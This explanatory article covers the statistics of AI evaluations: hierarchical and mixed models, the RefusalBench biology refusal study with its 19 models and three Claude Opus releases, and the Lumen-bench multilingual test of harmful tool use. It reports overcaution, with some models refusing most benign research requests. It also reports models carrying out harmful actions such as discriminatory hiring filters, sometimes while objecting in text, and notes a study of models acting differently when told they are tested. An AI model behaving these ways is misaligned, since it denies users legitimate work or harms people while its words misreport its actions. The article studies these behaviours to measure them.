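Evaluation data usually have more levels than questions and AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* announcement describes data in which questions are repeated and grouped into subdomains within domains, and several AI models often take the same tests. HiBayES is a method for analysing scarce data, since a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

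*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer its own distribution. In its comparison of two AI models, each AI model's overall ability is a draw from a shared distribution, so the AI models are random effects. An AI model's ability in a domain, such as coding, is a draw from a distribution centred on its overall ability, and its ability on one coding benchmark is a draw from a distribution centred on its coding ability.

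The estimates are therefore partially pooled at every level. An AI model's estimate on one benchmark moves towards its estimate for the whole domain, which moves towards its overall estimate, which moves towards the estimates for the other AI models. A low score on one reasoning test thus lowers the same AI model's estimate on another.

Ten weapons prompts give little evidence of how reliably an AI model refuses weapons requests, and its record on 500 fraud prompts may add some. But if the developer separately trained the model to refuse weapons requests and fraud requests, a good record on fraud could make its refusals on weapons look better than they are.

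The layers also determine how much each domain counts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding items right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, mostly because there were five times as many reasoning items. The HiBayES estimate was roughly two-thirds, halfway between the two domain scores, because it weights each domain equally rather than each item. Neither weighting is correct in any absolute sense, so evaluators have to state which one they used.

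Hierarchical analysis makes little difference when there is plenty of data. Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items each. Ordinary tests favored GPT-4o on two of them, and the hierarchical analysis found similar differences.

HiBayES is a Bayesian method, so the analyst must specify a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. These assumptions matter a great deal when data are sparse. Critics object that priors are subjective, but Luettgau and colleagues answer that readers can scrutinise an assumption once it is stated. They also recommend checking what data a prior would predict before fitting the model.

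The check is necessary because the prior in their own comparison put 95% of its probability on a spread between AI models below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, and refusal and failure rates can differ far more than that. In the worked calculation, one AI model failed two of ten prompts, in a population centred on a log-odds of −4. Its pooled failure rate was 15% with a between-model standard deviation of 2. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the rate would be about 2%, and the estimate would reflect almost none of the evidence against that AI model. More data can overcome a prior like this, but two AI models provide very little information about the spread.

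A second feature of HiBayES is risky for safety work. Luettgau and colleagues treat two AI models as equivalent when the narrower of their 95% intervals lies inside the wider one. But an interval can be wide simply because the evaluator ran few tests. An AI model whose failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 39% would count as equivalent to one with a rate between 5% and 6%, even though the evaluator doesn't know whether the two rates are similar.

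### How leaving out the question changes a ranking

When every AI model answers the same questions, a hard question lowers all their scores. A paired comparison, which compares the models question by question, removes the effect of this shared difficulty, so the estimated difference between two models is often more precise than either model's score.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the idea from two AI models to any number. The basic equation is

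score = overall mean + AI model effect + question effect + noise

The AI model effects are fixed because the aim is to compare these particular AI models, and the question effects are random. Like the linear probability model, this equation uses scores directly rather than log-odds.

Mandujano Reyes applied it to six small, openly available AI models, using 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Their accuracy ranged only from 23.8% to 29.1%. The first mixed model had a random effect for the subject but not for the individual question, and the standard error of the difference between two AI models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a direct paired test. The subject effect had barely made the comparison more precise, because all six AI models had answered questions from the same subjects.

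That reduction is enough to change a ranking claim. Version 0.2 of Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 27.8% and version 0.1 scored 23.8%, a gap of 4.0 points. Six AI models make 15 pairs, so a cautious analyst requires a gap of about 2.9 standard errors for each pair instead of the usual two. The gap between the two versions is 3.1 standard errors with the question effect, so the analyst can say that the newer version is better, but without the effect it is 2.5, which is too small to support that claim.

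Correcting for the number of comparisons affected the overall results more. Five of the 15 pairs looked different before the correction, whether or not the tests were paired. After it, only three still did in the paired tests and two in the full mixed model. The third pair, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, missed the mixed model's threshold with a p-value of 0.0034 against a limit of 0.0033, which is too small a margin to base a purchase on.

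The risk of finding a false difference grows quickly with the number of AI models compared. In a simulation with four equally good AI models, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time. The 22 AI models in NIST's analysis make 231 pairs. If they were all equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about a dozen false differences on average.

### The objection to mixed models

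Mixed models produce narrow intervals partly because they make more assumptions. The analyst has to choose a distribution for the random effects and decide how the effects of AI models and questions combine. The basic equation above, for example, assumes that a question's difficulty on the log-odds scale is the same for every AI model. If that is false, the interval may be too narrow.

NIST concedes that its mixed model requires more assumptions than the regression-free method, but says that the model also provides some ways to check them and that a failed check can expose a problem in the benchmark itself. NIST claims greater precision only for mixed models that are well specified, meaning that their assumptions fit the data.

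This reply is reasonable, but it covers only assumptions that the data can test. The simulations support NIST's method more strongly than the real benchmarks do, because in a simulation the analyst knows the true accuracy and can check whether a narrow interval still contains it. Nobody knows the AI models' true generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

Luettgau and colleagues found that the usual assumptions failed on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 agent tasks. On most tasks, the AI models either always succeeded or always failed, a pattern that a standard mixed model handles badly. A version that allowed for these extremes predicted the data better. Refusals may well show the same pattern, since an AI model may refuse some requests every time and answer others every time. An evaluator who sees this pattern can report the regression-free interval for generalized accuracy next to the one from the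 mixed model. If the two differ greatly, the mixed model's result depends heavily on its assumptions.

### NIST's draft advice on reporting

AI 800-3 covers statistical methods. NIST's advice on running and reporting evaluations is in a separate document, AI 800-2, which it released as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks for a stated objective, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and the comment period closed on March 31.

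NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. In July 2026, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the initial draft.

According to Princeton University's comment, the draft's analysis section names two sources of variation: randomness in an AI model's responses (W in the formulas above) and the hypothetical sampling of test items (V). The draft also warns that the statistics may leave out other influences, such as prompt format. It advises evaluators to qualify their claims and to consider publishing item-level results as well as the aggregate.

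The advice about item-level results is the most useful for refusal rates. A reader who sees only "80% refused" can't tell A from B. With ten results for each prompt, a reader can calculate both V and W, compare two AI models prompt by prompt, and recalculate the average with different weights. A developer may have good reason to keep the wording of harmful prompts private, but it can still publish the results under anonymous prompt numbers.

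Neither document is mainly about safety rates. NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to other properties of AI models, such as robustness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, excludes refusal testing from its guidance, along with tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and the interpretation of results. Evaluators who publish refusal rates therefore have to adapt guidance written for capability tests and decide for themselves how far each rate generalises.

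## RefusalBench: one prompt set, 19 AI models and three releases of Claude Opus

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared how 19 AI models respond to biology research requests. They ran the test in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts.

The researchers wrote 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. The prompts in a set ask for the same task and differ only in the risk tier of the subject, which is benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful ends). The researchers assigned the tiers using fixed rules based on public databases and official lists. If an AI model answers the benign prompt but refuses the dual-use one, the task itself can't be the reason for the refusal.

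Each AI model received every prompt five times, for 705 responses per model. The system prompt, which was the same every time, described a helpful research assistant and asked for as complete an answer as possible.

Three AI judges, from NVIDIA, Cohere and AI21, sorted each response into one of five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal (a deflection, or an answer to a different question), direct refusal, and non-responsive. The researchers used the majority label. They added NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super to the test late and, to keep NVIDIA from grading itself, used only two judges for it, the one from AI21 and a new one from Meta. Several analyses exclude Nemotron 3 Super and cover the other 18 models.

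### An average that describes no AI model

| AI model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6.0% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
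| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.4% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
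| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Across the 19 AI models, the mean refusal rate on benign prompts is 18.2% and the median is 3.0%. Thirteen models refused 6.0% or less, with an average of 1.6%, and the other six refused 32.3% or more, with an average of 54%. A researcher who planned for a refusal rate of 18% would have been off by at least 12 percentage points for every model.

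The mean also depends on which AI models the researchers chose to test. Anthropic made four of the six models that refused most often. Weighting the 13 developers equally, instead of the models, lowers the mean from 18.2% to 13.9%.

A normal random effect fits these data badly. A normal distribution on the log-odds scale with the same median and mean as the data would have a standard deviation of about 3.4. It would put about a fifth of AI models, or four of the 19, between 6.0% and 32.3%, but none falls in that range. If the distribution were right, the chance of finding the range empty would be under 2%, although this figure overstates the evidence because the range was chosen after seeing the data. A mixed model that assumes this distribution could give an AI model with few results a pooled estimate inside the empty range, and it would treat 20% as an ordinary outcome for an untested AI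 model.

Averages over regions have the same weakness. The six AI models from Asian developers refused 16.8% of benign prompts on average, but without Kimi K2.6 the figure is 1.9%. Weidener and colleagues found no sign that the developer's region predicts refusal, but warn that their test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### What counted as a refusal

Weidener and colleagues give three definitions of a refusal. In their methods they count direct refusals and non-responsive answers. In their results they count direct and indirect refusals. In a supplement they describe the main test as having counted all three. The choice makes a large difference for some AI models, as their breakdown of the dual-use responses shows:

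| AI model | Direct and non-responsive | Direct and indirect | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 31.0% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9.0% | 17.0% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The published rates match the middle column, so the rates below use that definition too. The widest gap is for DeepSeek R1 on benign prompts, where its rate is 0.4% in the main results and 11.9% in the supplement. The supplement's figure is probably higher because it includes non-responsive answers, such as cut-off ones, which are not refusals but are no more useful to the person who asked.

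The judges gave three different labels to about 2% of responses. Nearly all of those disagreements were over the kind of refusal, and the researchers conclude that their headline rate is unaffected. That is true only if every kind counts as a refusal, but under the definition they used in their results, some kinds do not.

The paper also has smaller inconsistencies that don't affect its main findings. The published combined rate for benign prompts across 18 AI models is 20.0%, but the individual rates for those models average 19.2%. One passage gives the range of overall rates as 0.6% to 94.9%, and another gives 0.1% to 94.6%.

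### Is it the developer?

The researchers tested whether the developer predicts refusal with an ordinary logistic regression, without random effects, on 12,684 responses from 18 AI models:

logit(chance of refusal) = b₀ + b₁ × Anthropic + task type + risk tier

The variable "Anthropic" is 1 for responses from the four Claude models and 0 for all others. The estimate of b₁ is 3.05, and e^3.05 gives the published odds ratio of 21.03. For requests of the same type and tier, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for the Claude models as for the other 14.

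The refusal rates themselves are much closer than that. The Claude models refused about 79% of all prompts and the others about 18%, so the Claude models refused a little over four times as often.

A single odds ratio also combines three tiers with very different gaps. The last column is calculated directly from the rates, without adjusting for task type.

| Tier | Claude models | Others | Odds ratio |
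|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100.0% | 25.2% | infinite |

Because the Claude models refused every dual-use prompt, the researchers refitted the equation without that tier, and the odds ratio fell to 12.91. They call this their primary interpretable estimate, though the abstract reports 21.03. Neither number describes behavior on benign prompts well, and that is where most legitimate users would encounter the difference.

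The interval around the estimate of 21.03 depends on what the analyst treats as independent evidence. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, and so do responses from the same AI model. Grouping (clustering) the responses by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34. Clustering them by AI model, with GEE, gave the same estimate but an interval of 5.70 to 77.55, which is 3.6 times as wide on the log-odds scale.

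Clustering by prompt accounts for chance in the choice of prompts. It gives the narrower interval, which shows how far the odds ratio might move if the researchers wrote another 141 prompts and sent them to the same 18 AI models. Clustering by AI model accounts for chance in which models were tested, and it gives the wider interval, which Weidener and colleagues call the honest one. A claim about a developer needs the wider interval because it extends beyond the models tested. Sending more prompts would shrink the narrower interval, but the comparison would still be between four AI models and 14.

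Even the wider interval is probably too narrow. The usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, which is why Liu and colleagues used resampling for their four Chinese-developed AI models. The four Claude models also provide less evidence than four independent models would. Taking the majority result of five tries per prompt, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict on all 141 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6's rates are within a point of theirs in every tier. The researchers point out that the effect keeps the same direction when they remove any one Claude model, but that would be expected if three of the four behave almost identically.

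A rough check with ranks suggests that the evidence looks strong if AI models are the unit of comparison, but much weaker if developers are. On benign prompts, the Claude models ranked second, fourth, fifth and sixth out of 19. Four models drawn at random would rank that high about once in 100 draws. But a claim about developers needs a comparison with developers drawn at random. When each developer's models are averaged, Anthropic ranks second of 13, behind Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and a developer drawn at random could easily rank that high.

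Refusal rates can also vary widely between models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts, while its GPT-5.4 Mini refused 4.3%.

The results therefore support the claim that the four Anthropic models, as people accessed them in May 2026, refused biology research requests more often than most of their competitors. Results from four models can't establish that the next Claude model will do the same, or what about Anthropic causes the refusals.

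### From an average odds ratio to a model-specific one

The odds ratio of 21 is a population-average figure because the equation behind it has no random effects. The researchers also fitted a mixed model with a random effect for each AI model and each prompt. The variance was 2.70 between AI models and 0.85 between prompts. An AI model one standard deviation above the centre has about five times the central model's odds of refusing, and a prompt one standard deviation above the centre has about 2.5 times the central prompt's odds of being refused.

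Weidener and colleagues report no odds ratio from the mixed model, but the square-root shortcut from the worked calculation gives a rough one. With the two variances added together, the multiplier is

√(1 + 0.346 × 3.55) = 1.49

The log-odds effect rises from 3.05 to 4.55, and the odds ratio from 21 to about 94. The higher odds ratio compares a Claude model with another developer's model on the same prompt, when each is at the same point in its own group. With only the between-model variance, the comparison still averages over prompts, and the odds ratio is about 69.

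These numbers are illustrations, not findings. The shortcut assumes bell curves, which the benign rates plainly don't follow, and it works worst at extreme rates, such as the Claude models' 100% refusal rate on one tier. The supplement also gives a different variance between prompts, 0.405, which would lower the 94 to about 80. The researchers describe their estimate as stable across all their equations, which is odd because a mixed model with variances this large should give an odds ratio well above 21.

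The model-specific odds ratio of 94 is also hard to interpret. When every developer adopts a safeguard, such a ratio describes a change in each AI model. But no AI model changes its developer, so here the 94 is only a comparison between two different products.

### The AI model or the filter in front of it

The researchers attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning whatever mix of training and filtering Anthropic ships. They don't claim to have measured the models alone.

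Of the 2,223 refusals from Claude models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the same recorded reason, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues take this as one sign that the refusals come from a few stock responses rather than case-by-case reasoning.

The tag is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests. When a response came back with a marker saying that a filter had blocked it, the researchers automatically recorded it as a direct refusal on grounds of safety policy, without showing it to the judges. If most of the Claude refusals were recorded this way, the near-perfect agreement comes from the coding rule. The markers are better evidence, because they mean that something other than the AI model's written answer stopped the request. In a separate test with 15 prompts that any AI model ought to refuse, every refusal from a Claude model was a filtered response. It is less clear whose filter it was, because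 the researchers attribute the marker to Anthropic's API in some places and in others to Amazon Bedrock and OpenRouter, two services that resell access to AI models.

RefusalBench also tested four other system prompts on five AI models, using 36 of its prompts. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94.4% and 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's between 80.6% and 87.2%. Amazon Nova Pro's ranged from 0% to 86.7%, and Mistral Large 3's from 0% to 35.6%. A filter that screens prompts before they reach the AI model and ignores the system prompt would produce steady rates like Claude's.

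This is suggestive, but the contrast comes mostly from one of the four system prompts, which instructed the AI model to refuse when in doubt. Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused nothing under the other three. The Claude models could hardly refuse more under that instruction, because they already refused all the borderline and dual-use prompts in this subset. On benign prompts, Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% under the original system prompt and 61.7% under one that described the user as a qualified researcher. With only 12 benign prompts, that difference could be chance. If it is real, either the filter's input includes the system prompt or the AI model is making some of the refusal decisions.

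Anthropic's documentation at least confirms that such filters exist. *Streaming refusals* says that, starting with the Claude 4 models, the API returns a refusal signal whenever a classifier, an automated screening system, intervenes. *Refusals and fallback*, which covers later releases, warns that beneficial life sciences work can trigger the biology classifier.

A refusal is equally unhelpful to an API user whichever part of the system produced it. The source matters when someone applies the RefusalBench rate to another setting, because a company that uses the same AI model with different filters may see a different rate.

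### Why a refusal rate misranks AI models

A refusal rate ranks AI models by how much they refuse. To see how well they choose what to refuse, an evaluator needs their rates on two kinds of prompt. Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic medicine, subtracts the share of false alarms from the share of real cases that a test catches. For RefusalBench the main version is

J = refusal rate on dual-use prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts

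An AI model scores 1 if it refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, 0 if it refuses both kinds equally often, and below 0 if it refuses benign prompts more often.

| AI model | Overall refusal rate | Rank by refusal rate | J, dual-use prompts | J, must-refuse prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 1 | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 2 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 7 | 0.787 | 0.970 |
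| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 8 | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 10 | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 19 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses nearly everything and Llama 3.3 70B answers nearly everything, which puts them at opposite ends of the ranking by refusal rate. Both have a J close to zero because neither separates risky requests from safe ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but has the highest J of all 19 models.

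J also has problems, the most serious being the choice of prompts that an AI model is supposed to refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not obviously right, and the researchers concede that only independent experts could say which refusals were warranted. The last column of the table shows J recalculated with the 15 prompts that any AI model ought to refuse in place of the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, because it refused 96% of the attempts with those 15 prompts but few of those with the dual-use prompts. GPT-5.4 Mini's J falls.

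Weidener and colleagues use the dual-use version for their main results. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study, uses the other version on its current leaderboard, *RefusalBench*, and calls that version the paper's headline metric. An undefined "J" could therefore refer to either version.

The must-refuse test is also small, with only 15 prompts, each run five times. Seven AI models each refused all 75 attempts, and the published 95% interval for that perfect score is 95.1% to 100%. For a claim about similar prompts, one should count each prompt once, which reduces the lower limit to about 80%.

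J gives equal weight to a needless refusal and a missed dangerous request. Compared with Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.20 answered 18 more of every 100 dual-use prompts but wrongly refused 74 fewer of every 100 benign ones. If the two kinds of request were equally common, Opus 4.7 would be the better choice for anyone who thinks answering a dual-use request is more than four times as bad as refusing a benign one. If benign requests were 100 times as common, answering a dual-use request would have to be more than 400 times as bad. Readers can make this calculation from the two rates, but not from J alone.

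Neither the refusal rate nor J measures partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both refused fewer than a fifth of dual-use prompts, but Flash Lite fully complied with 93% of them, while Pro fully complied with 16% and gave partial, hedged help with another 64%. Of the 18 models that the researchers class as frontier (all but Llama), nine refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth. The researchers left for a later study the question of whether such answers would really help someone planning harm.

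Two later benchmarks also measure the two kinds of error separately. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, pair 61 routine tasks with 46 constructed threats. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusal rates range from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the threats. AI models asked to carry out the tasks refused legitimate research more often than the threats, so a high overall refusal rate in that test may consist largely of mistaken refusals.

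The other benchmark, BioTIER (Marshall et al., 2026), treats answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones as separate failures. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives each of 52 AI models two scores, one on requests it should decline and one on requests it should answer. Publishing both scores avoids having to choose weights, but it doesn't produce a single ranking.

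### Three releases of Claude Opus

The researchers gave Anthropic's Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 the same 141 prompts, which let them compare the results for each prompt across releases.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All prompts | 75.0% | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Youden's J | 0.671 | 0.667 | 0.234 |

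To test whether two releases differ, Weidener and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is made for paired yes-or-no results. Prompts that both releases refuse, or that both answer, tell the test nothing about a change. It looks only at the prompts on which the releases disagree. If the refusal policy hasn't changed, each disagreement is like a coin toss, as likely to go one way as the other. The usual statistic is

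(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ counts the cases that only the later release refused and n₂ those that only the earlier one refused. The researchers also applied a small correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it.

RefusalBench first compares single tries, matching the first try of one release with the first try of the other, and so on. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, three of the 703 matched tries went from answer to refusal and three went from refusal to answer, which is no evidence of a change. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 112 went from answer to refusal and one went the other way, giving a test statistic of 107.

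That second number overstates the evidence, because five tries at the same prompt are not independent. It is safer to count each prompt once, by the majority of its five tries. By that count, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. A fair coin would give 23 identical tosses about once in four million attempts, so even on this cautious count the change is almost certainly not due to chance. Of the 23 prompts, 21 were benign and two were borderline.

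The fall in J from 0.67 to 0.23 comes entirely from those benign prompts. Opus 4.5 already refused every dual-use prompt, so later releases could not improve there. The objection about weights does not apply, since Opus 4.7 refused more benign prompts than Opus 4.6 and no more dual-use ones. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression in calibration, not a safety improvement. That seems right for ordinary research requests. However, they did not try to trick the AI models, so Opus 4.7 may have become harder to manipulate in ways the test did not measure.

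The cause of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, describes new cybersecurity safeguards that automatically block prohibited or high-risk requests. But some of the false alarms were on biology work, and users blamed an updated classifier for the surge, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. A change in the filter would fit the researchers' view of the access path, but a change in training could also have produced these refusals.

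Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 matched almost perfectly, so anyone who had tested both had good reason to expect Opus 4.7 to refuse about a third of benign prompts. The published 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 27.6% to 39.6%. Treating each prompt as a single piece of evidence widens it to about 22% to 48%, and Opus 4.7's rate is still far outside. Both intervals cover only the uncertainty about Opus 4.6, not the effect of changes Anthropic might make.

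Applied Scientific Intelligence tested the next release, Opus 4.8, on May 29, 2026, and found a benign refusal rate of 57%. Two of the three judges had changed, but that probably matters little for a Claude model if most of its refusals never reach the judges. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 also reports substantially fewer over-refusals than with Opus 4.7. Over four consecutive releases, the refusal rates on the same benign prompts were 33%, 33%, 77% and 57%.

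A refusal rate measured on one set of prompts also can't be safely applied to another. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*. Its rate on RefusalBench is about 140 times as high. Anthropic's requests covered many sensitive subjects, while RefusalBench covers one field that Anthropic guards closely.

Knowing the developer is not enough to predict a new release's safeguards, even within one generation. According to Anthropic's model reports (2026), Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same biology safeguards as Opus 5, while Opus 5.5 has broader ones. The safeguards on a single release can also change. In August 2026, a new classifier led Claude Fable 5 to hand about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable AI model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A rate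 measured in July would therefore have been out of date by September, even though the product's name was the same.

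## Two multilingual studies: AI models with no failures and effects that reverse

The Claude models in RefusalBench refused every dual-use prompt, so their odds ratio for that tier was infinite. An AI model that never fails a safety test causes the same problem. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) found three such models among the 30 they tested in *Lumen-bench* and had to leave them out of their main regression. Another study from October 2026 examined whether AI models behave differently when told they are being tested. Its average effect of language is close to zero for some languages only because large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

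### Lumen-bench: harmful actions in five languages

Lumen-bench tests what AI models do as well as what they write. Each model could use 21 ordinary office tools for tasks such as filtering job candidates, deleting files or making payments. The researchers wrote 108 requests in Portuguese to misuse these tools, such as by excluding all single mothers from a hiring round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then translated the requests into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi.

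Every request came in six versions, one plain and five with an added sentence of social pressure, such as a claim that the legal department had already approved it. Each version ran under two system prompts. The "ethical" prompt included an instruction to refuse unethical, illegal or harmful requests, and the "neutral" prompt did not. There were 60 trials for each scenario and 6,480 for each AI model.

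A trial counted as a failure if the AI model made a tool call that carried out the harm, whatever its text said. An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, decided which trials were failures. About 9% of the failures came with a refusal or an objection in the text, so a test that looked only for written refusals could have missed them. One of the researchers checked 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with the judge in 89% of them on whether the action was harmful. Nobody checked the judge's decisions this way in the other languages.

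| AI model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.05% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.50% |
| Mistral Large | 8.41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.99% |

Across all 30 AI models, the mean failure rate is 8.2% and the median is 1.4%. The five worst models account for 70% of the failures. The 27 AI models that failed at least once have a mean log-odds of −3.7 and a standard deviation of 2.1, so the invented population in the worked calculation (mean −4, standard deviation 2) was fairly realistic.

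### Separation: why three AI models dropped out

The average failure rate was 2.76% under the ethical prompt and 13.64% under the neutral one. To estimate the system prompt's effect within AI models, Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for system prompt, language, request type and pressure type, and a fixed-effect intercept for each AI model. The neutral prompt multiplied the odds of failure by 11.47 (95% interval 6.54 to 20.10).

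Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 do not contribute to that estimate. Logistic regression finds the values that make the observed results most probable. For an AI model with no failures in 6,480 trials, log-odds of −8 would give an 11% chance of that result, −10 would give 75%, and −12 would give 96%. A lower value always fits better, so the best estimate is minus infinity. Statisticians call this separation, which happens when some combination of the variables (here, just the name of the AI model) perfectly predicts the outcome for part of the data.

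Software often prints a finite number even when the estimate is infinite. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, give an example from a survey about visits to a lake in Texas, in which everyone who had paid the lake's annual fee had also visited it. The regression gave an odds ratio of 8.7 million for paying the fee, with a p-value of 0.98. An analyst who looked only at the p-value might wrongly conclude that the fee was irrelevant. Infinite estimates can also occur in large samples. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) reports them from about 5.5 million observations.

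Leaving out the three AI models doesn't distort the odds ratio for the other 27. Beck (2018) explains in *Estimating grouped data models with a binary dependent variable and fixed effect* that once a group with no events has its own intercept, the other variables make no difference to how well the equation fits that group, so the group contains no information about their effects. But the result now describes only AI models that fail at least sometimes.

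The choice matters more in percentage points. The neutral prompt raised the failure rate by an average of 10.9 points across all 30 AI models and 12.1 points across the 27. Beck found the same pattern in data on political leaders. Democracy raised the chance that a country's leader had a graduate degree by 26 points across all countries, and by 29.5 points when he excluded countries where no leader had ever had one. He argues that either figure is defensible, because the data can't show whether the effect in an all-zero group is zero or just too small to have produced an event.

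For the three AI models in Lumen-bench, treating the effect as zero is probably accurate enough on these scenarios. None of them failed in 3,240 trials with the neutral prompt, so any increase in percentage points must be very small, although their odds ratios could still take almost any value.

The odds ratio of 11.47 also does not describe the average over AI models. The average rates imply an odds ratio of only 5.6, with or without the three AI models. As in the worked calculation, the effect within one AI model is larger than the effect on the average. An odds ratio of 11.47 raises one AI model's rate from 0.1% to 1.1% and another's from 10% to 56%.

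An analyst who wants to keep the AI models with no failures can use an estimator that always gives finite values. The most common is probably Firth's, published in 1993, according to *Bias Reduction as a Remedy to the Consequences of Infinite Estimates* (2021). For a single rate, Firth's method amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to the data, which turns 0 in 6,480 into 0.008%. A mixed model also gives a finite estimate, through partial pooling.

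### What zero failures prove

If an AI model's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%. Statisticians approximate the bound for n trials as 3/n. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. By this rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million requires about three million trials with no failures.

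The true rate may be far below the bound, and a small trial produces a high bound for any drug. People still sometimes use the bound as an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators, for example, require companies to use 3/n when they assign a frequency to a side effect that no trial showed but patients later reported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make such side effects look more common than they are.

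*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares how well a result with no failures distinguishes between two possible failure rates. With 520 prompts, such a result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. A benchmark of that size is useful for common failures but provides very little evidence about rare ones.

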